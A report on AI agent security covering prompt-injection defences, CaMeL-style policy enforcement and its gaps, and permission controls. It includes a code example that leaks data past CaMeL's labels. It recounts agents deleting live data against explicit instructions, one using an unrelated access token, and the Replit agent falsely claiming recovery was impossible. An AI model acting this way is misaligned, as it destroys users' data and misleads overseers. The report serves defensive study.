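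The published browser results don't show whether the two layers fail independently, because they report only the combined effect. Two independent layers that each missed 5% of attacks would let through one in 400, roughly the rate seen with Opus 4.8, but one excellent layer and one useless layer could produce the same figure. Testers would have to test each layer alone, then compare the number of attacks that get past both with the number expected if the layers were independent.

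The other July tests show that the probes can miss the same attacks that the model fails to resist. In coding, the probes reduced the rate of successful attempts on Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%. On Mythos 5, the rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11, though that rise may be chance. Most of the attacks that worked on Mythos 5 evidently got past the probes as well.

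### How realistic were the attackers?

Anthropic points out that Shade had two advantages real attackers usually lack. It could practice on the test scenarios themselves, and it could attempt each one many times. A real attacker usually does not know how the victim has set up the agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. By this argument, real attacks should succeed less often than the published rates.

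The argument is weaker for widely used products because attackers can practice on their own copy. The relevant measure is then the success rate of their best text, which may be much higher than the average over hundreds of mostly failed attempts.

The testers also lacked some advantages that real attackers have. In the coding test, Shade was trained on earlier models and did not adapt to Opus 5. Anthropic says the attacks in the September browser test were developed against Opus 4.7 and then reused on newer models. If the attacks in the July browser test had a similar origin, nobody had tried to adapt them to auto mode. Anthropic has also run a live bounty in which people attack the newest model directly, but it was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the July figures.

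So real attackers could succeed at higher or lower rates than the published ones. The published rates are good evidence that careless attacks with copied text will rarely work on these models, but much weaker evidence about a skilled attacker who spends weeks on one product.

### Is a low rate enough?

Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, has long argued that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, since attackers will exploit the remaining 1%. Willison (2025) also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

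Willison compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a website form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending their own commands and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation because instructions and data reach it as one stream of text. For this reason, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. OpenAI conceded the same month that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's report on Opus 5.

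That report was more hopeful about the July results, describing attacks on Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software as failing in almost every case. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, also acknowledged the progress, although one reader commented that people will always find new vulnerabilities and exploit them. Anthropic has been more careful than the headlines. When it released Opus 4.5, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and said it was aiming for agents that can do valuable work "without significant prompt injection risk", a goal that still allows for some risk.

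Much of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Willison and the National Cyber Security Centre ask whether anyone can rule the attack out, and nothing in the 2026 results shows that anyone can. The hopeful reading is based on how often attacks work, which has fallen substantially. A low rate can be enough when the possible harm is small. Companies already accept that employees sometimes fall for fraudulent emails, and they limit the damage in other ways.

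The comparison with employees is limited, though, because people differ, and a trick that fools one may not fool the next. Thousands of agents running the same model are likely to share weaknesses, so a text that works on one has a good chance of working on many.

Whether a rate is low enough also depends on how many attacks an agent encounters. If a company has 1,000 employees, and each employee's agent encounters one planted attack a month, the company faces 12,000 attacks a year. At Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate of 0.1%, about 12 would succeed. The company could tolerate that if each one only added a silly sentence to a summary, but not if even one stole the customer database.

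To show by testing alone that the chance of any success in a year is only 1%, the company would need about 3.6 million independent attempts without a success, roughly 2,800 times as many as in the browser test.

The trained defenses of the best 2026 models are probably good enough for an agent that can only summarize public web pages. But the published figures do not support relying on training and classifiers alone when an agent has access to customer records and a way to send them out. For such cases, the National Cyber Security Centre advises assuming that some injections will succeed and using ordinary software to limit what a deceived model can do.

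## CaMeL and other designs that enforce rules outside the model

CaMeL is a design for agents that uses ordinary software to limit the effects of planted instructions, instead of relying on the model to resist them. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper.

### From a request to an email

Suppose a user types, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting. His address and the document's name are in the meeting notes." An ordinary agent reads the notes before deciding what to do next, so anyone who can edit the notes can influence what it does. An attacker has added a false address for Bob and an instruction to forward the user's recent emails to a stranger.

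CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, the software that runs a program line by line. The first model, the planner, sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but never the notes. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python. Simplified, the program looks like this:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes("latest")
name = extract("document Bob asked for", notes)
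address = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The second model, the extractor, carries out the two "extract" steps. It reads the notes but has no tools, so it can only return a value such as an email address. The interpreter stores that value without showing it to the planner.

This is enough to stop the line about forwarding emails from working. The planner finished the program before anything opened the notes, and the program has no step that forwards the inbox. The line may completely fool the extractor, but the extractor can't call a tool, and the interpreter runs only the planner's program.

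Willison (2023) proposed the division between a planner and an extractor in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, and Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in it. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that when the task is to email Bob a document, the extractor can return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program then follows the planner's intended steps but emails the document to the attacker.

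CaMeL therefore attaches a record, called a capability, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts as the sources the value came from and the people who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit these restrictions, so the record for the address shows that it came from the notes. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the call and the records of its arguments, then allows or denies the call.

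An operator could allow emails only to known, trusted contacts and require the user's approval for any other recipient. The attacker's address would fail that check. But Bob's real address also came from the notes, and if Bob is a new contact, the user would have to approve it too. A second kind of policy avoids some of these approval requests by checking whether the recipient is already allowed to read everything in the message. If Bob has access to the document, his real address passes and the attacker's does not.

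### What the design guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent's tool calls always follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. If the planner wrote an "if" statement into the program, untrusted text may determine which branch runs, but it can't add a branch. The second is that the interpreter enforces the policy on every tool call.

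This guarantee holds only if the user's request and the tool descriptions are honest, the operator has labeled each data source correctly, the interpreter works as intended, and the policy forbids the harm in question. But it holds even if the extractor resists no attacks, so it covers planted text that no tester has tried.

Control-flow integrity gives little protection if the plan already allows every action. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL with its policies switched off on a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so the file's contents could trigger any of them. Planted instructions succeeded in two runs, even though the agent never left its plan. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in their tests.

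### What the protection costs

The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks, including some in banking and Slack, and 629 combinations of a task with an attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from CaMeL's creators, in which CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

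No attack within CaMeL's stated scope succeeded, although AgentDojo counted two successes. According to Garby and colleagues, the user in the first case had asked the agent to pay whatever a document said, and the attacker had changed the document. In the second, the agent quoted hotel reviews that mentioned the attacker's hotel, and the benchmark's text matching counted the mention as a success.

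Researchers who reran CaMeL in 2026 confirmed its security but found a much larger drop in the number of ordinary tasks completed. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of the 629 attacks succeeded and that the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Two other groups measured the effect of the policies separately.

| Ordinary tasks completed by CaMeL | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
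| Banking, 48 attempts per model | 32 to 34 | 18 |
| Slack, 21 tasks per model | 13 to 17 | 4 to 6 |

The banking results come from Garby and colleagues, and the Slack results come from *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026). All three groups were comparing CaMeL with their own systems, so they had little reason to tune it. Their models and setups also differed from the original ones, which may explain part of the gap from 77%.

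Still, the table shows that splitting the work between two models left most of the tasks achievable, and that the policies then ruled out about half of those or more. A careful operator would want some of these refusals. For example, a user who tells an agent to pay the bill in an email is asking for untrusted text to determine a payment, which a strict policy forbids.

### Harm that the rules allow

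Suppose the attacker changes the document's name in the notes instead of Bob's address. The new name belongs to an old price list, which Bob is also allowed to read. Every check passes, and Bob receives the wrong prices. CaMeL's policies control where data may go, but they can't check whether it is true.

The same applies when the agent's output is text. Someone who can edit the notes can put false statements into a summary of them, and the user may act on it. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the CaMeL paper explicitly left such attacks out of scope.

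Policies can also be wrong or out of date. An article published by O'Reilly describes an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce that researchers at the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. The researchers planted instructions in a web form for sales inquiries. When an employee later asked the agent to process the inquiry, it sent customer data to an outside server. Salesforce had a list of trusted domains, but one of them had expired and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars, so the software applied the rule correctly and still let the data out.

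A stricter list blocks more legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested fixed payment rules on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two current models. The rules stopped seven tool calls that served the attacker, but also refused a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut task completion from 100% to 80%. Both models had already resisted the test's attacks without the rules, so on this benchmark the rules reduced task completion with no measurable benefit. The seven blocked calls suggest that the rules could still help against a better attack.

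CaMeL's policies also check only one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or passed on before the agent finishes. Checking individual calls can't enforce this rule, because the agent breaks it by leaving out a step. Their extension examines the planner's program before it runs and searches all its possible paths for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it describes that path to the planner, which tries to repair the program. To keep the search finite, the extension assumes that every loop could stop after any number of iterations, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

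When no rule gives a clear answer, these systems usually ask the user. If the system doesn't recognize Bob's address, it may show the address and ask whether to send the document. A user who has approved dozens of such requests may approve an attacker's address without reading it. Willison considers this a serious weakness and notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

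### Leaks through side effects

An agent can reveal a secret without sending it. If a program visits a web page once for every unpaid invoice in a private file, the page's owner can count the visits and learn how many invoices are unpaid, even though no call contains private data. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's creators themselves demonstrated two leaks through side effects and said that the system was vulnerable to them.

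Garby and colleagues found another in the way CaMeL keeps its records. If a program says "if the balance is above a million, email a stranger", CaMeL blocks the email, because the decision to send it depends on private data. The following version has the same effect and gets through:

```
rich = True
low = True
if balance > 1000000:
    low = False
if low:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("stranger@example.com", "Hello")
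```

CaMeL marks a variable as private only when a line that changes it runs. If the balance is high, the program sets "low" to false and skips the line that changes "rich". Because "rich" keeps its original value and its public label, the program sends the email. If the balance is low, it sends no email, so the stranger learns whether the balance is high or low.

The planner would have to write such a program without having seen the attacker's text, so this is more a gap in the guarantee than an easy attack. Garby and colleagues found a more worrying leak in the loop that lets CaMeL retry after a program fails. Whether the policy blocked a program can depend on a secret, and the loop does not track that dependence. An attacker does benefit from repetition here, because each retry can reveal one more bit of the secret.

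Garby and colleagues responded by designing a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that its labels limit how untrusted or private data can influence the result. The proof covers agents that write and run their own code, but it does not rule out leaking a secret through whether a program finishes.

### When the next step depends on untrusted text

Many useful requests can't be fully planned in advance. If a user says "read my latest emails, and if one of them asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar", the right action depends on what strangers wrote. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that requests of this type make up 44% of the banking tasks in AgentDojo and 43% of the Slack tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks.

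Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built an agent called FIDES that handles some of these tasks. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the main model in FIDES chooses one tool call at a time. Software labels every piece of data to show whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was, and only people who could read every part may read the result. If Ana, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

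The software enforces two main rules: an action with serious consequences must be based on trusted data, and information may go only to people allowed to read it. An ordinary agent soon gets stuck under these rules, because after it reads one untrusted email, everything it does counts as untrusted. FIDES hides untrusted text in a named variable, so the main model can pass it to a tool without reading the text.

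For the meeting request, FIDES can have an isolated model check whether any email proposes a meeting and restrict its answer to "true" or "false". The main model receives only that answer. An attacker can make it wrongly "true", but one bit cannot carry an instruction to forward the inbox. Costa and colleagues suggest that operators may treat such short answers as safe enough to act on. But an attacker gains more control over the agent as it uses more of these answers. Ten yes-or-no answers can select any one of 1,024 paths, if the plan has that many.

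With no defense, 152 of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o. With FIDES but no policies, 21 succeeded, and with the policies on, none did. These counts exclude cases that the benchmark misjudged. The next table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed.

| Setting | No defense | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
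| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Except in travel, FIDES completed many of the tasks that the ordinary agent could no longer complete under the policies. The travel policies allowed most tools to run on untrusted data, so they didn't reduce the number of tasks the ordinary agent completed, while GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. The tests did not use the forced yes-or-no answers, so they don't show how well those work.

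Garby and colleagues built an agent in their own language whose planner can declare, before reading anything, that a particular piece of untrusted data may be used for a sensitive action. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked it to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. A rule about where data came from can't distinguish the genuine request from the false one, since both come from the same file.

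Agents that operate a computer through its screen face the problem constantly because they have to react to what appears. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents and reports that the defended agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended one. A fake cookie banner still misled the defended agent, presumably because the plan has to allow for cookie banners and an attacker can display a fake one.

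### When one agent instructs another

A guarantee that holds for one agent can fail when several work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, one that searched a database and one that sent messages. They asked the coordinator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outsider.

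The first two agents behaved correctly. But the coordinator then put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treats a request as coming from its user, so it trusts every word. It wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' data to the outsider.

In a broader test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used CaMeL separately. Despite this low average, the researchers could construct an attack that exploited the gap. Their fix, which sends instructions and untrusted data to the next agent through separate channels, cut the rate to zero, but the agents completed fewer tasks. The drop in completed tasks was smaller for stronger models.

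An agent's memory creates a similar vulnerability. If the agent saves planted text and later reads it as a trusted note, the text has lost its label. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that keeps these labels across requests.

### Simpler rules

Few companies will build an interpreter that tracks every value, and many don't need one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent on the principle that once it has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Each design gives up some flexibility.

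| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and returns, for example, yes or no | Get its own file wrongly counted as an invoice |
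| Dual model | A planner handles values that it can't see | Supply a false value, such as an address |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program | Supply a false value, unless a policy catches it |
| Context minimization | Software deletes text the model no longer needs | Influence the steps before the deletion |

CaMeL is an example of the "code, then execute" pattern. Another pattern, in which the software deletes the user's words before the model writes its answer, also helps against malicious users. If a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to offer a huge discount, the software can turn the message into a database search, delete the message and let the model answer from the search results alone.

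A quick way to check a proposed agent is to see whether it combines the three elements of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and external communication. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, collect secrets and send them out. Removing any one of them makes this theft impossible. The agent that emails Bob has all three, since it opens private documents, reads notes that others can edit and sends email.

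Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent must have supervision, such as human approval of its actions. An email assistant could satisfy the rule by reading only messages from trusted senders, by working without private data, or by sending only to trusted recipients.

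Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending data out. An agent that reads strangers' text and can delete private files, but can't send anything out, lacks one part of the trifecta. An attacker can still make it delete the files, and Meta's rule covers that case.

Both checks are easy to apply because they depend only on what an agent can do, but this also makes them blunt. They count both a harmless reply to a colleague and a leak to a stranger as external communication, whereas CaMeL lets an agent have all three abilities and examines each use of them. The classification can also become outdated. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026), which describes a similar rule for tools, warns that attackers can manipulate inputs that a company once considered trustworthy. Meta does not claim that its rule prevents an agent's own mistakes, excessive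 permissions or false statements in an answer.

### Why repetition does not wear a rule down

Suppose attackers plant text in 10,000 sets of meeting notes, and the extractor returns the attackers' false value for 1% of them, or about 100. If all of these values are outside addresses, and the policy allows documents to be sent only to people who may already read them, no outsider receives a document. The same would be true with a million sets of notes and about 10,000 false values. If the planted text in the 10,000 sets instead names the wrong document, about 100 people could receive one that they are allowed to see but didn't ask for, and that number grows with the number of attempts.

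Testers can check a rule by assuming that the attack on the model has already worked. Zhou and colleagues did this with their system, ELBA, which enforces rules through the programming language in which the agent must write its actions. Their 2026 models resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's Slack attacks even without the rules, so those attacks could not show whether the rules worked. Whenever a model received data that contained an attack, they therefore replaced its whole prompt with that data, so that the attacker's text became its instructions.

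Without policies, up to 42% of these forced attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none succeeded in 735 runs on each of four models. This result is better evidence about a rule than a failed attack on the model would be, because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker is. However, the models completed 494 to 558 of the 735 tasks without policies and only 294 to 351 with them.

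There is less evidence about attackers who adapt to the rules. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds similar defenses, tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. On a small open-weight model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They acknowledge that this attack may have been weak.

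These rates are above zero even though Progent's check on each call is deterministic. A language model writes the permissions and can widen them as the agent works. That model reads untrusted text, so an attacker may be able to get it to allow more, which removes the main advantage of a fixed rule.

Software also needs something definite to check. The O'Reilly article argues that the software should receive a consequential action as a structured command, with a named recipient and an amount, and never as free text. If an email says "wire them their balance", a model may interpret the request, but the software should take the balance from the company's own records and compare the payment with the limit.

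Limits on amounts, recipients, destinations and the order of steps fit this form. A rule of this form can't determine whether an email is a phishing attempt, so the operator can only limit the consequences when a model misjudges one. For instance, the operator can let an agent that sorts suspicious emails move them to a folder from which the user can retrieve them, but not let it delete anything.

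## Agents that deleted data, and the permissions around them

An agent can delete the wrong data even when nobody is trying to mislead it. Between July 2025 and April 2026, three agents doing ordinary work deleted data their users wanted to keep. All three users had given written instructions that should have prevented this, but the agents' access still allowed it.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats such errors as a problem of authorization. Users rarely list everything an agent must leave alone, so the agent must infer the limits from context, and it can overstep them while completing the task. Three of the four coding agents it compared destroyed an old settings file. *SNARE* (2026) found out-of-scope steps, such as deleting files nobody had mentioned, in 19.5% of 10,000 runs on harmless tasks. The test focused on situations that tended to cause such steps, so the rate in everyday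 work is probably much lower.

Developers train against this behavior. OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made while they were working. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. Such training can make accidental deletions rarer, but it does not determine what happens after one occurs.

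### A code freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr, his instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent nevertheless ran destructive commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

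The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and Replit's platform had no way to enforce it. The development version also shared a database with the live app, which Lemkin had not realized. The access that let the agent experiment therefore also let it delete live data.

The agent then wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. This was false, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still save.

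Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said would "prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. Replit now says its agent cannot modify the live database and can read only a copy. However, if the agent deletes a table from the development database, publishing the app can still delete the same table from the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so this protection depends on the user reading the warning.

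### An instruction lost during a long task

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. Willison (2026) reproduces her instruction, which ended "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began moving old emails to the trash in bulk. Within about three minutes Yue sent a question and three orders to stop, but the commands kept running until she reached the computer and shut the agent down.

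When a session grows too long for the model, the software replaces earlier parts with a summary, which is called compaction. Yue concluded that her instruction had been lost during compaction. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, a condition her earlier trials had not tested.

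This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't explain why her later orders to stop failed. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that when Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it did and had violated it. But her question had just repeated the instruction, so the agent could have given that answer even if the original had been lost.

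The agent had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, described this as the deletion of Yue's entire inbox. Her description probably overstates the loss, because archived emails still exist and mail services usually keep trashed ones for a few weeks.

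Yue wanted only suggestions, so the agent needed permission to read her mail but not to change it. With read-only access, the agent could have lost the instruction without doing any harm. The agent promised to remember a new rule about getting approval first, but a model might fail to follow that instruction too.

### A token in an unrelated file

Jer Crane's company PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token, which works like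 a password for software, in a file unrelated to the task. With that token, it deleted the live database in nine seconds.

Cursor's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked, and the project's rules prohibited guessing. Crane published what he called the agent's confession, a list of the rules it had broken. The text suggests that the model had access to the rules, but it is much weaker evidence about why the deletion happened, because a model can write a convincing but false explanation of an earlier action.

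Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that narrower tokens existed but conceded that the company had not made the choice clear. Most of those tokens limit which projects or environments software can reach, rather than what it can do there. Even a narrower token for managing a live service's domains might therefore have been able to delete that service's storage. Crane proposed limiting tokens by operation as well, which would have prevented this.

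Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the customer wanted them back. The agent used an older route that deleted volumes immediately and made the ordinary backups look unavailable too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway also had off-site backups for disasters. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. PocketOS therefore had a chaotic weekend but did not lose three months of records. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions by the older route would now have the same 48-hour delay.

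Without the off-site copies, one such error could have ruined a small company, even if the agent performed very well on average. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes the only copy of a database once in 100,000 tasks. A company that gives it 50 tasks a day, 250 days a year, has about a 12% chance of losing the database within a year.

### Limiting what one mistake can do

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group for companies that build advanced AI models. Its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) says that how much damage follows when something goes wrong can depend on deterministic limits on an agent's tools and surroundings. The brief is mainly about attacks, but it notes that the same measures can prevent accidents.

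Different controls would have helped in different accidents.

| Control | Replit | OpenClaw | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials limited to the task | Prevents the deletion | Prevents it if the agent can only read mail | Prevents it if the token can only change domains |
| Separate test and live systems | Prevents the deletion | Little help, since the task needed the real inbox | Already in place, but the token worked on both |
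| Network access only to approved services | Little help | Little help, since the agent needed the mail service | Prevents it if Railway is not on the list |
| Delay before permanent deletion | Allows recovery | The trash folder probably served this purpose | Allows recovery |
| Backups the agent cannot reach | Allows recovery | Allows recovery | Allowed recovery |

Delays and backups are useful because they can work even when nobody foresaw the mistake, but someone has to notice it in time. PocketOS would have noticed within minutes, but a company might not miss a rarely used archive until the 48 hours had passed. Backups also don't include anything that changed after the last copy, and they cannot undo an email to the wrong person.

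A sandbox restricts which files and services a program can reach. OpenAI gave an early version of Codex no network access while the model was working, and explained that with access the model could have accidentally destroyed data in a remote database. In July 2026, several users of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reported that it had deleted their files or databases. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) found that every reported case involved full access without a sandbox. This is what one would expect if sandboxes prevent such deletions, but the evidence would be stronger if we knew how many people used each setting.

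NVIDIA's security testers reached similar conclusions after six months of attacking agents. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four recurring failures: too many people could use the agent, its tools could run any code, nothing limited the agent's outgoing connections, and the agent could read passwords or tokens stored as plain text. The last failure also contributed to the PocketOS accident. NVIDIA recommends keeping credentials in separate software that supplies a short-lived, narrow token when a task needs one, and revoking the token afterward.

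Most often, the developers had tried to prevent harm by telling the model in its system prompt to avoid risky behavior, sometimes with a second model as a judge. The testers routinely got around both. Limits on outgoing connections slowed the testers considerably, but they could still persuade some agents to reveal secrets in the chat. Limiting connections therefore doesn't make it safe to leave a token where the agent can read it.

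Narrow permissions take effort to maintain. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting access for one task and removing it afterward, but notes that this is inconvenient for recurring work, such as updating a calendar every day. Many products instead give the agent broad access and ask the user before each risky step.

Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, describes strict permission controls for a personal assistant. The software treats every tool as able to change data unless its description marks it as read-only. It holds each change until the user approves that exact operation, and the approval expires after ten minutes. Lambert argues that this would have stopped both the OpenClaw and the Cursor accidents. But these controls work only if the agent cannot act outside the tools they cover. The Cursor agent sent its command straight to Railway with a token it had found,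 so a check on its official tools would not have stopped it.

### Prompts that people stop reading

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual commands.

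Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked to approve them. It hired 1,053 people for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

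The participants were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose database was at risk. However, they knew someone was evaluating them. The exact rate may not apply to other users, but the decline during a session is good evidence that frequent requests make people less attentive.

Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with them switched off, and about 43% of users of the command-line version have created a rule that always allows programs such as Python, which can run almost any command. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals people click through can create an "illusion of oversight".

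### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most of these requests with trained models. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of checking. The software allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and search. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can usually review and undo with version control. Everything else, including shell commands and actions outside the project, goes to a classifier. When a user turns auto mode on, the software suspends broad rules like "always allow Python", since they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier.

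The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If the first stage flags an action, the second reasons about the same information more carefully and makes the final decision. Both stages check whether the user authorized the specific action, not just whether it would help with the task. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorize deleting branches on a shared server.

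The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the check and keeps out most planted instructions, which auto mode's probes look for separately. But the classifier sometimes cannot determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, for example, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

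Anthropic published these error rates for the original version.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system much less annoying, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to accidental deletion, but it is also the least precise. It represents about nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 30%.

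In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might have taken "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no version that did more good than harm.

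The classifier has since improved against some attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were more malicious than ordinary mistakes, so the 7% cannot replace the 17%.

### When an imperfect gate is better

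In the study with hired testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of those it blocked. They refused only six of the 116 it allowed, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. Asking these testers to check every command after auto mode would have added very little protection.

An approval request looks like a firm rule, because the software runs nothing until someone clicks. But its real miss rate depends on the person. If people skip the requests in a share s of sessions and approve a dangerous command with chance a in the rest, the share that gets through is

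s + (1 − s) · a

provided that dangerous commands are equally common in both kinds of session. With s at 25% and a at 86%, about 90% get through. Even if everyone else read every request perfectly, the 25% of sessions without requests would leave a higher miss rate than auto mode's 17%. For a company that cannot make its staff read every request, the classifier is clearly the better choice.

An expert who checks each command carefully may catch far more than 83% of dangerous ones. Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be less safe for such a person, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

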